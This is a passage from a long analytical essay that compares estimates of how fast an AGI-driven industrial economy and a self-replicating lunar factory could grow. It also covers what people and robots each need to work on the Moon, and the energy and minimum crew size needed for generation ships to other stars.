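| Labour is free and factories keep their present hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers do the work, at a cost | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Factories run as hard as they could in an emergency | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Construction delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. In a one-product economy that could grow at rate r without delays, a delay of L years reduces the growth rate to g, where g = r × e^(−gL). A one-year delay lengthens a doubling time of 1.7 years to 2.3 years, but it lengthens a doubling time of four months to ten months. Binder's table assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories today take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168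 days.

Poorer ores have a smaller effect, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is the most worrying metal. Ore mined in 1900 was about 2% copper, compared with roughly 0.5% today, and an economy five times the present size might need ore at 0.25%, which would double the equipment needed per tonne of copper. But iron, which a fast-growing economy needs most, is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

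Energy is a harder constraint. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and climate damage to limit the burning of coal and gas. An economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double, because power plants take a long time to repay their construction costs. He calculates that a solar-powered electricity industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, while the machine-tool industry needs about a month.

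How fast the economy would grow depends partly on how much of its output the owners want to consume. Binder estimates that it would double every 20 months if they reinvested half of the output.

He also thinks keeping the methods of 2017 makes the estimate too low. Offices, canteens and payroll systems exist only because companies employ people. Cheap labour would also change which machines are worth building. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is a better investment. Some old methods would become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill that used more workers and less equipment. With changes like these, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing the offices, which on its own gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling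 in about nine and a half months. The rest of the gain depends on rougher estimates of how flimsy machines can be and how far labour can replace them.

All these rates apply to an economy that has already changed its proportions. Today's economy has the wrong proportions for such growth, like the example with 80 machines in steelworks, because it has too many shops and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would first double about four years after AGI arrived, and double again two years later.

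### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough note from Forethought, describes how growth might begin before robots can do everything. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones would let it advise each worker in real time and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again, for a one-time increase of about tenfold. The estimate assumes that ordinary workers and firms could come close to the best, but some of the gap between firms reflects location and prices, which good advice cannot change.

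In the second stage, robots replace human workers, and factories begin to copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar first estimate the initial doubling time from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of its physical capital. This implies a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten to a year or less because robots could work at night and AI could manage the plants better. Their second estimate assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented space and hurried construction is expensive, then shorten it again to account for cheaper mental labour. Their summary gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of industrial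 robots most recently took six years to double.

Their agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it appears, because he suggested their first method and both calculations start from the productivity of existing American factories.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the growth to accelerate, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot population, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit within six years, so a physical limit must eventually break the pattern.

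Davidson and Hadshar look for that limit in a third stage, in which very small machines build things because small objects are quicker to make. Extending the learning curves until Earth can hold no more robots gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second. A doubling time of less than a second is implausible, so the curves do not apply that far from the data. They rely more on biology, taking days or weeks as the fastest plausible pace because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But a machine economy that starts from rock has much more to do in each generation than flies and rats, which eat food that other organisms have already made.

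### Chips, missing tasks, demand and regulation

Chip plants are slow to build and depend on specialised suppliers, so chips could limit the growth of everything else. Binder argues that robots and chips make up a small share of total output, and that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth significantly. But in his detailed figures, with both costs ten times higher and factories keeping their present hours, the doubling time rises from about 15 months to just over two years. The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is also very uncertain. He uses an estimate of the human brain's processing power whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold test covers only part of it. Even if chips are a small share of costs, spending more on them might not speed up their supply chain. Industry could perhaps manage the first few doublings with spare capacity and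 simpler chips, and then have to wait for new plants.

Economists have concentrated on a broader version of the problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so that the scarcest task limits the total. They call such tasks weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

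(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, their rough figure for mental work, would then raise output by less than a fifth.

Their case of 95% automation conflicts with Binder's view. The formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output, after which growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5% of tasks. For the same 5%, or one task in 20, Binder concludes that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The results differ mostly because the formula holds the amount of remaining work fixed, while Binder moves workers from the other 19 tasks into the last one. His assumption is more plausible if the last task is fitting pipes than if it requires years of training. He adds that engineers would probably have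 automated the last task by the time output had grown 20-fold, but this is a forecast about technology and can't be derived from input-output tables.

When Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with machines improving at the rate they have across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend. If every industry improved as fast as computers have, growth would become explosive, but not until around 2060. These preliminary results depend on a measure of past automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT and call "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

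Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will be delayed because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. It predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

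The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast incomes, which include the value of childcare and medical treatment, while Binder counts physical output and leaves out services that factories do not need. Binder's measure is more useful for a self-replicating factory, because a shortage of childcare workers would not stop it from growing. But a task that the factory needed and could not automate, such as repairing a pump, would limit its growth in the same way as a part it had to import.

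Growth might also stop because nobody wants more goods. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That demand could sustain growth for the first few years, but a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. After that, somebody would have to want new products or still more factories. Binder expects firms and countries to keep reinvesting because those that stopped would fall behind their rivals, though this argument is weaker if a single owner dominates.

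Governments could also forbid it. Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but could hardly stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be much richer. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation. His faster estimate, a doubling time of four to eight months, assumes that AGI removes regulatory delays altogether. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because the tables are good evidence of how quickly existing kinds of equipment could reproduce but don't show when AI will be able to run that equipment or whether people will let it.

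### From Earth's economy to a lunar seed

Even if American industry could double in one year, a seed on the Moon could take longer. The equation for the Von Neumann growth rate assumes that industry works equally well at any size, so that half the equipment makes half the goods. This is a fair approximation for an economy with many steelworks and chip plants, but it fails for a 100-tonne seed because a chip plant cannot be scaled down to one-millionth of its size and still work. A seed also has no room for the thousands of specialised machines that American industry uses. It would have to rely on a few general-purpose machines that each did many jobs, usually more slowly than specialised ones.

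The methods would also differ, because factories on Earth use air, water and fossil fuels, none of which is readily available on the Moon. Copper is cheap on Earth, but lunar soil contains so little that making products with even a small share of copper would require a great deal of digging. Electricity, which limits growth in Binder's solar-powered economy, would come from cruder generators, and the supply would have to last through the lunar night.

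A few differences would help the seed grow faster. Small machines can be quicker to copy than large ones. Nobody on the site would consume the output, and there would be no existing economy to convert. But copying would slow if the owner used part of the output for satellites. The evidence so far suggests a doubling time longer than a year, at least at first, though no one has enough data to calculate it.

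The uncertainty matters a great deal because errors in the doubling time compound. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year grows to about 105 million tonnes (100 × 2^20) in 20 years, while one that doubles every five years grows to only 1,600 tonnes (100 × 2^4). The last column below shows how much mass would have to come from Earth if the factory could make 99% of its added mass on site.

| Doubling time | Mass after 20 years | Imports at 99% closure |
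|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 105 million tonnes | 1.05 million tonnes |
| 2 years | 102,400 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes |
| 5 years | 1,600 tonnes | 15 tonnes |

Even a nearly closed factory would therefore need about a million tonnes of imports in the fastest case, half of them in the final year. Metzger and colleagues planned to land a few dozen tonnes at most. The table also leaves out spare parts. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year and 1% of the replacements came from Earth, the fastest case would need roughly another 150,000 tonnes.

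If Earth could send no more than 1,000 tonnes a year, the annual doubling would stop after ten years. After 20 years, the factory would have a mass of 1.1 million tonnes, about 1% of what uninterrupted doubling would have produced.

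## What people and machines each need to live off Earth

A seed on the Moon that also had to keep a crew alive would use part of its output for air, food and shelter, so it would take longer to copy itself. NASA has decades of records of what astronauts consume, but nobody has comparable records for factory robots on the Moon, so estimates of their needs have to come from design studies and simple physics.

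### A person's budget

The human body uses little energy, but it is expensive to supply that energy as food and to surround the body with air. *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (Anderson, Ewert and Keener, 2018), a NASA reference work for engineers, uses an 82-kilogram astronaut as its standard case. This person eats food containing 12.6 megajoules a day, equal to a steady 146 watts, and gives off nearly all of it as heat.

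The daily amounts below are planning rates for crews on the surface of another world, from *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows what the crew would still need from outside if they recycled water as well as the International Space Station does and recovered oxygen from exhaled carbon dioxide.

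| Supplies for one person | Per day | Per year | Per year with recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged food | 2.39 kg | 872 kg | 872 kg |
| Water for drinking, food, washing and toilet | 3.20 kg | 1,168 kg | 23 kg |
| Oxygen | 0.84 kg | 307 kg | 174 kg, as water |
| Total | 6.43 kg | 2,347 kg | 1,069 kg |

The station now recovers 98% of its water, according to NASA. The rate was 93 to 94% until engineers added a device that dries the brine left over from urine. This cut the loss by at least two-thirds.

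Oxygen is harder to recover. The equipment splits water into oxygen and hydrogen, then combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make water and methane. To supply one person with oxygen for a day, it must split 0.94 kg of water, which also yields 0.105 kg of hydrogen. At the conversion rates that Lynch and colleagues give, this hydrogen can turn 0.57 kg of carbon dioxide into 0.47 kg of water, enough for 0.42 kg of oxygen. Only half of the oxygen is recovered, because much of the hydrogen leaves in the methane and none remains to react with the rest of the carbon dioxide.

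Food has no such loop and makes up four-fifths of the supplies still needed after recycling. Its moisture, 0.98 kg a day, could in principle replace all the water that the other two loops lose. A well-equipped crew on the Moon, where the soil also contains oxygen, would therefore depend on Earth mainly for food.

Real missions carry much more than the table suggests. Lynch and colleagues calculate that two people staying for two weeks, with four outings in spacesuits and no recycling, would need 436.7 kg, or 15.6 kg per person per day. Tanks and their covers account for 117 kg of that, though the tanks hold only 52 kg of gas, half of which is used to refill the airlock. The total also covers clothing, towels and medical supplies, but no spare parts.

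People also need a narrow range of conditions. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives 20 to 25°C and 30 to 60% humidity as the range in which crews perform well. According to Anderson and colleagues, astronauts have reported missing steps in procedures when carbon dioxide reached about 3 millimetres of mercury, only 0.4% of normal air pressure on Earth. Spacesuits run at low pressure, so someone who goes straight into one from normal cabin air can get decompression sickness. For crews who often work outside, the latest recommendation Anderson and colleagues cite is a habitat with little more than half the normal pressure and 34% oxygen. This shortens the preparation for each outing but raises the risk of fire and limits the materials designers can use.

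The habitat in the two-week example has 20 cubic metres for two people. Longer stays need more room. The International Space Station has about 390 cubic metres of habitable space for a usual crew of seven. Its solar arrays supply at least 75 kilowatts, or more than 10 kilowatts per person, although much of that power runs laboratories.

Shielding a crew from radiation takes a great deal of mass, most of which could come from the Moon. In 2019 the Chinese lander Chang'e 4 measured about 1.4 millisieverts a day on the lunar surface. At that rate, an unshielded astronaut would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in about 14 months. Many designers would bury the habitat under two or three metres of soil. At 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, a two-metre layer over a roof of 100 square metres weighs 300 tonnes, and robots would probably have to move it before the crew arrived.

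Crews also want a way home. The part of the Apollo lander that carried two astronauts off the Moon weighed about 4.7 tonnes with fuel, and it took them only to lunar orbit, where they boarded another spacecraft.

Growing food on site would reduce deliveries but use a lot of power. Metzger and colleagues recall that in the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin considered crewed manufacturing colonies on the Moon impractical, partly because of the power needed to grow food. If lamps and crops together turned 1% of the electricity they received into food energy, one person's diet would need about 15 kilowatts of continuous power, a hundred times what the body uses.

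### Gravity, pregnancy and childhood

All these figures are for healthy adults on missions of limited length. A settlement would also need children, and biologists know almost nothing about whether people could have them on the Moon or Mars.

The Moon has one-sixth of Earth's gravity and Mars a little over a third. Aircraft can imitate these levels for up to 30 seconds at a time. Only the 12 Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon have felt partial gravity for longer, according to The Space Review, and the longest stay was about three days. Studies in orbit show that weightlessness weakens bones and muscles, but they don't show how much gravity would prevent this, so the Moon's gravity might protect people almost completely or hardly at all.

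In *A City on Mars* (2023), biologist Kelly Weinersmith and cartoonist Zach Weinersmith concluded that the prospects for human settlement are much worse than enthusiasts suggest. Nobody has conceived or given birth to a child in space, and no mammal is known to have gone from conception to adulthood there. Researchers have flown embryos and pregnant animals for short periods. Those experiments cannot show how lunar gravity and radiation would affect a human pregnancy or a growing skeleton, so settlers would have to find out by experimenting on their own children.

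The Weinersmiths are also doubtful about sealed ecosystems that feed people and renew their air. The best-known trial, Biosphere 2, shut eight people in a large glass building in Arizona for two years from 1991. They went hungry, and oxygen fell so low that the organisers had to pump more in. The Weinersmiths recommend decades of research on reproduction and ecosystems before anyone tries to settle, and then sending a large population instead of a small outpost.

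These findings weigh heavily against permanent settlements in the near future. They matter much less for a lunar factory, because adults could work there for a few months and go home, as they do on Antarctic bases.

### A robot's budget

Metzger and colleagues allow 150 kg and 0.4 kilowatts for each humanoid robot in their plan for lunar industry. A robot running all day would use 34.6 megajoules, 2.7 times the energy in an astronaut's daily food. The popular claim that robots need less is therefore wrong about the energy used by the body alone. But a robot can use electricity directly. In full sunlight, six square metres of solar cells would run it, even at 5% efficiency, which Ellery gives as the upper end for simple cells made on the Moon. On the assumption above, the crops for one person would need more than 200 square metres of the same cells.

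The 0.4 kilowatts would not be enough to run a large AI model. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which AI companies began using widely in 2023, draws up to 10 kilowatts and weighs about 130 kg, nearly as much as the robot. One server could direct several robots by radio, even from Earth if the signal delay did not disrupt the work.

On the Moon there is no air to carry heat away, so a machine has to radiate it into space. The power that a radiator gives off is

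P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε a measure of how well its surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. At 27°C and an ε of 0.9, each square metre gives off about 410 watts. The robot needs a radiator of one square metre and the server one of 25. Both would need more in daylight, when the Sun and the hot ground warm the radiator.

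Radiation harms electronics as well as people, because fast particles can change data in memory or burn out a circuit. Spacecraft designers usually choose radiation-hardened chips, which are slow. The main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, runs at up to 200 megahertz, about the speed of a home computer in the late 1990s. But the small helicopter that travelled with it used an ordinary phone processor and made 72 flights in almost three years. Commercial chips can evidently survive for a while if the mission can tolerate occasional faults. Nobody has tried running racks of modern AI chips on the Moon to see whether they would last for years.

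Dust is a problem for anything with joints. According to Anderson and colleagues, dust in the bearings of the Apollo spacesuits had made movement very difficult after three days on the Moon. A humanoid robot has dozens of joints and would have to work for years, so it would need good seals and a supply of replacement parts.

The two-week lunar night is perhaps the hardest condition for a robot that runs on sunlight. To keep working through it, the robot would need 134 kilowatt-hours from batteries. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, these would weigh about 670 kg, more than four times as much as the robot. If it shut down and ran only a 20-watt heater, 34 kg of batteries would be enough. People cannot shut down, and someone who used only 2 kilowatts would need 3.4 tonnes of batteries for one night, so a crewed base would almost certainly use a nuclear reactor or be built at one of the few polar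 sites with long periods of sunlight.

China's Yutu-2 rover, which landed on the Moon in 2019, shut down each night while radioactive heaters kept it warm, and it continued to work for years. India's Chandrayaan-3 lander and rover, which had no such heaters, worked for about two weeks in 2023 and never restarted after sunset.

Shutting down for part of each month slows a self-replicating factory's growth. When Metzger and colleagues cut the working time in their model from 70% to 40% of the month, the factory's growth over the whole programme fell by more than a factor of ten.

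Spare parts are the least certain entry in both budgets. Lynch and colleagues give no standard rate for spares on crewed missions, because the amount depends on the design and on how much risk the planners accept. Metzger and colleagues assume that most lunar machines retire after one generation, which is two years in their main case, while the humanoid robots stay in service. They call the early retirement overly conservative, but keeping the humanoid robots in service looks optimistic because those machines have the most joints.

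### Per machine, per job and in total

The claim that machines need less than people do can mean that one machine needs less than one person, that a job takes fewer resources when a machine does it, or that all the machines together need less than a human settlement would.

When one robot is compared with one person, the claim is correct about nearly everything except the energy each body uses. The robot needs no food, pressurised room or return vehicle.

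The mass a robot uses for a given job also depends on how fast it works. In the two-week example, two people go outside four times. If each outing lasted eight hours, they would do a combined 64 hours of work outside and use about 6.8 kg of supplies per hour of that work. A 150-kg robot that worked 70% of the time and wore out after two years would use up about 0.012 kg of its own mass per hour of work. It could therefore work 500 times more slowly than an astronaut and still use less mass for the same job. This calculation leaves out the robot's power supply and operators, and the astronauts' habitat and vehicle home, which weigh far more than their supplies. It also assigns all the supplies to the outside work, although crews do useful work indoors too.

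Maintenance can spoil these figures. Anderson and colleagues describe a way to include the time that a crew spends looking after its own life support:

C = M × T / (T − t)

The effective mass of a life-support system, counting the working time lost to maintenance, is C = MT/(T − t), where M is the system's actual mass, T is the crew's working hours per week, and t is the hours spent maintaining the system. In a 60-hour week, 20 hours of maintenance raise the effective mass by half, and 45 hours quadruple it. As t approaches T, C grows without limit, because the crew has almost no time for anything except keeping itself alive. The formula also applies to robots that repair one another. Robots that spent 90% of their time on repairs would need ten hours of operation for every hour of other work.

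For a task that a robot cannot do at all, such as freeing an unfamiliar jammed part, no number of cheap hours is enough.

The claim fails for total power use, because the equipment the robots serve uses much more power than the robots do. The plan of Metzger and colleagues ends with between 60 and 100,000 humanoid robots, which at 0.4 kilowatts each would use between 24 kilowatts and 40 megawatts. In the first set of machines sent to the Moon, the three robots account for less than 2% of the 64 kilowatts, and the 3D printers for more than 60%. If power use per tonne stayed the same, the 40,000 tonnes of equipment in the fastest case would need about 330 megawatts. A base of 20 people using as much power per person as the space station would need about 0.2 megawatts.

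A machine industry could easily use a thousand times as much energy and material as a human outpost, though it would also produce far more, and nearly all of what it used would come from the Moon. So many machines could exist because each one needs little, so their low individual needs give no reason to expect that machines would leave most resources untouched.

### Robots or astronauts

The best-known recent case for sending only machines is the book *The End of Astronauts* (2022), by the astronomer Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees, Britain's former astronomer royal. They argue that robots alone should do almost all space science, including exploring the Moon and Mars, according to Physics Today's *More machine than human*. Physics World quotes them as having no doubt that machines can work in space more cheaply and safely than people. They accept that people are still better at thinking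 and making decisions but, according to Publishers Weekly, expect this advantage to keep shrinking.

The cost of human spaceflight seems to support them. New Atlas' *Humans in space* puts spending on Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, at $93 billion by early 2026. Artemis had then flown once, without a crew, though Artemis II has since carried four astronauts around the Moon. Much of the money went into developing a rocket and a capsule that later missions will use, so the total overstates the cost of each future flight.

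Some of the replies concern politics. The Space Review notes that robots attract less public interest and bring less national prestige than human crews do, and the reviewer in Physics Today expects such motives to put astronauts on the Moon soon, whatever the cost-benefit ratio. These are good predictions about what governments will do, but a factory can run without public interest or prestige.

The stronger reply is that people on site can improvise. When a fender broke on the Apollo 17 rover in 1972, the crew made another from maps and tape. Astronauts repaired the Hubble Space Telescope on several visits. By contrast, the German-built heat probe on NASA's InSight lander could not grip the Martian soil, a problem that a person with a shovel might have solved in an afternoon. Engineers tried for almost two years to push the probe down with the lander's arm and gave up in 2021.

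People are also faster, though by less than the Mars missions suggest. The crew of Apollo 17 drove about 36 km in three days. NASA's Opportunity rover needed 11 years to cover 42 km on Mars, where signals take many minutes and controllers are cautious. Drivers on Earth steered the Soviet Lunokhod 2 across 39 km of the Moon in about four months in 1973. It was roughly 40 times slower than the astronauts, far less than the 500-fold difference that would still be acceptable for the robot.

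Robots and people on the Moon would both depend on the industry that makes chips, which would be very hard for a lunar factory to copy. People's pumps, air monitors and suits contain electronics, and people would also need farms and medicines. A crew may reduce the need for the most advanced chips, because human brains can do work that would otherwise require AI, but it would still need ordinary ones.

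Goldsmith and Rees are also writing mainly about science, not about running a lunar factory. A scientific rover can wait weeks for instructions, but a growing factory has to fix thousands of small faults quickly, and this is where the human talent for repair is most useful. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to do nearly everything eventually, but still call a human presence in the early stages "highly desirable (but not mandatory)".

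Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025) lists the same advantages for robots and adds that they would not age and could repair themselves, but it ends by favouring human missions as well. One reason it gives is that forecasts about AI may be wrong, so it would be a mistake to wait for machines that might not arrive. That seems a sensible reason to keep both options open, though it doesn't support the idea that people would be cheaper.

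NASA's current plan uses both people and machines. NASA's *What Is the Moon Base?* describes a first phase of robotic landers and rovers, a second phase from 2029 to 2032 for power, communications and cargo, and only then a permanent outpost for astronauts. The agency intends to land a crew in 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026). But Lausson's *« Trop dangereux »* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants to keep outings in spacesuits to a strict minimum because of the dangers and have robots do most of the construction. Astronauts would then spend much of their time supervising machines from inside a shelter. This would still make use of their judgement and their skill at indoor repairs, while reducing the most dangerous part of the job.

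### What robots can do without help in 2026

Machines are already good at travelling on their own. The Mars rover Perseverance steers itself around rocks for most of its driving. An AI model on Earth also planned two routes of more than 200 metres each, which the rover drove in December 2025 after engineers had checked the commands in a simulation. In 2024 China's uncrewed Chang'e 6 landed on the far side of the Moon, collected soil, took off, docked with another spacecraft in lunar orbit and sent about 1.9 kg back to Earth. Controllers had planned each step in advance, and the lander worked on the surface for two days.

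Chemical processing is at a much earlier stage. An experiment on Perseverance made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air between 2021 and 2023. At the consumption rate Lynch and colleagues assume, this would last one person about three and a half hours. The experiment showed that the process works on Mars, but a factory would need to run it at a scale thousands of times larger.

Machines are weakest at skilled manual work. Operators on the ground regularly use a large robot outside the space station to replace parts, but engineers designed those parts for it and people guide its movements. The robot most like those in Metzger and colleagues' plan is Robonaut 2, a humanoid meant to take over maintenance, which NASA sent to the station in 2011. It flipped switches and handled tools in tests. It developed electrical faults after astronauts fitted it with legs in 2014, and in 2018 it went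 back to Earth for repairs that the crew in orbit could not make.

Metzger and colleagues measured autonomy on roboticist Hans Moravec's scale. "Insect" robots follow fixed responses, "lizard" robots recognise what objects are for, "mouse" robots learn from success and failure, "monkey" robots understand what others intend, and "human" robots reason abstractly. Metzger and colleagues expected mouse-level robots by 2030 and human-level ones by 2050, and thought the mouse level would be enough to complete the lunar industry. AI has not developed in this order, because today's models can already reason about abstract problems, while robots still have trouble with the varied handling and repair work that a factory needs from the start.

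No robot has yet refined metal on the Moon, built a structure there or repaired another robot. The next missions will do little to change this. A Pittsburgh company whose first lander failed in 2024 plans to try again near the south pole by the end of 2026. Two rovers will then look for ice but not mine it. NASA's VIPER is due in 2027 and the nuclear-powered PROMISE by late 2028.

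## Why human travel to other stars may take generations

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light years away, about 100 million times as far as the Moon. Voyager 1, the fastest spacecraft now leaving the Solar System, would need about 75,000 years to cover that distance. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light, almost 180 times as fast as Voyager, would need 424 years, or about 17 generations of 25 years. People could make such a voyage only if their descendants finished it, if they slept through it, or if machines raised them after arrival.

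### Speed and energy

The kinetic energy of one kilogram at 1% of light speed is

½v² = ½ × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹² joules

or 4.5 trillion joules. A 100,000-tonne ship would need 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about three-quarters of the energy the world uses in a year. A one-tonne probe would need a hundred-thousandth of that, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in 52 days. Both figures are minimums, because engines waste energy and a rocket also has to accelerate its own fuel.

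A mass of 100,000 tonnes is fairly light for a crewed ship. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares published designs, the lightest of which is 300,000 tonnes without propellant. Another design, built from stacked rotating rings, would carry 100,000 people in 10 million tonnes, or 100 tonnes per person. At that rate, a crew of 1,000 would need the 100,000 tonnes used here. A small ship would probably need more per person, since radiation shielding makes up over 90% of the ring design's mass and a small habitat has more surface to shield per occupant.

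A faster ship, travelling at 10% of light speed, could arrive within one lifetime, in 42 years. But the energy needed rises with the square of the speed, to about 75 years of the world's present energy use. Dust also becomes more dangerous. A one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about a kilogram of TNT at 1% of light speed, and of about 100 kilograms at 10%. The expectation that the voyage will take generations is therefore a judgement about engines and budgets, since no law of physics requires it.

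Hein and colleagues cite estimates that the world economy could afford a very large crewed starship sometime between 2300 and 3000, if growth continues at roughly its present pace. An industry that doubled every year or two could afford one much sooner. But cheap energy would shorten a 424-year voyage only if engineers could also build engines that used it to make the ship go faster.

The most recent designs come from a competition that the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a British non-profit, held for ships on a 250-year voyage. Project Hyperion's *Design Competition Results 2025* (2025) gives the required population as 1,000, plus or minus 500. The winner, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 km long with fusion engines. It would take about 400 years to reach Proxima at 1% of light speed, which exceeds the competition's 250-year target. Accelerating at a tenth of Earth's gravity, as planned,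 it would reach cruising speed in about 35 days. Even a 100,000-tonne ship would need an average of 150 terawatts to do that, more than seven times what humanity uses. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) remarks that the 400 years might as well have been 4,000, because nobody has a practical way to propel anything so large. Davies (2025) explains in *Project Hyperion Competition Results* that the competition concentrated on the habitat and its society. Its entries are therefore better evidence about how people might live on such a ship than about whether it could fly.

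### The smallest crew

Estimates of the smallest safe crew range from 98 people to 44,000. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives the lowest estimate, based on a simulated voyage of 6,300 years at 200 km per second, roughly the top speed of a NASA probe as it falls past the Sun. The program tracks every person aboard. Each year it removes the dead, pairs men and women of permitted age at random, checks that they are fertile and not too closely related, and adds any babies. The ship holds 500 people, and a disaster kills 30% of them in year 2500 of the voyage.

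Marin and Beluffi first found that a bad rule about births could cause a crew of any size to die out. They allowed women two children on average, between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300 years. Some people are infertile or die young, so two children per woman were too few to replace the population. Marin and Beluffi then allowed women three children on average while the ship held fewer than 450 people, and let nobody conceive once it reached that number. With parents aged 32 to 40 and no children between relatives, 50 founders succeeded in about half of the simulated voyages, 68 founders in at least 94%, and 98 founders in all of them.

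Each case was run only 100 times, so a case with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The disaster strikes when the ship is already full. The same disaster in the first century of the voyage could be fatal, but that case was not explored in detail.

The anthropologist Cameron Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) gives the highest estimate. It recommends 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only about 150 years, with 10,000 as the absolute minimum. Marin and Beluffi looked for the smallest crew that could avoid extinction and close inbreeding, while Smith started with the number he wanted to land, about 10,000, and worked backwards, allowing for a catastrophe on the way. In Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), he says that 10,000 people could survive "even a bad disease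 sweep" and still arrive in useful numbers.

The models also treat genetics differently. Smith allows for mutation, natural selection and drift, which is the random loss of gene variants in a small population. Marin and Beluffi leave all of these out and therefore call 98 a lower limit. But drift on its own explains little of the gap on a voyage of four centuries. If N people pair at random, the share of their genetic diversity that remains after t generations is about

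(1 − 1/2N)^t

After 17 generations, 98 people would keep 92% of their genetic diversity, 1,000 people would keep 99%, and 10,000 would keep 99.9%. Rare variants disappear faster than overall diversity declines, and people who have no children reduce the effective population size. Even so, going from 1,000 people to 10,000 preserves very little extra diversity, so the case for Smith's larger number depends mainly on the risk of disasters.

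Smith and Marin later worked together on *World ships*, which recommends modules of about 1,000 people, with as many modules as planners want. One layout has eight modules and about 4,000 people. Modules could be sealed off from one another in an epidemic. In support of the module size, Hein and colleagues list early farming villages around the world, which averaged 1,088 inhabitants. The villages show that people can live contentedly in groups of that size, but they are weaker evidence about isolation, because villagers traded with and married people from neighbouring villages.

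A larger crew also needs less control over reproduction. The crew of 98 survives only because someone checks the population every year and decides who may have children, at what age and with whom.

### Air and food for four centuries

At the rates NASA uses for surface crews, 1,000 people would consume about 995,000 tonnes of food, water and oxygen in 424 years, ten times the mass of the ship. Recycling as good as the International Space Station's would reduce this to about 453,000 tonnes, most of it food. The ship therefore has to grow its own food and return the waste to its farms. Hein and colleagues cite a simulation in which 500 people on a mixed diet need 0.45 square kilometres of growing area, or 900 square metres per person.

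Growing the crew's food for the whole voyage, at 15 kilowatts per person, would take less than a two-thousandth of the energy needed to reach cruising speed. The hard part is keeping a small ecosystem stable without Earth's oceans and atmosphere to absorb disturbances.

Biosphere 2, the sealed building in Arizona, shows how such a mistake can develop. Microbes in its rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Nobody had planned for the concrete walls to absorb much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off, which kept the plants from turning it back into oxygen. In 16 months, oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%.

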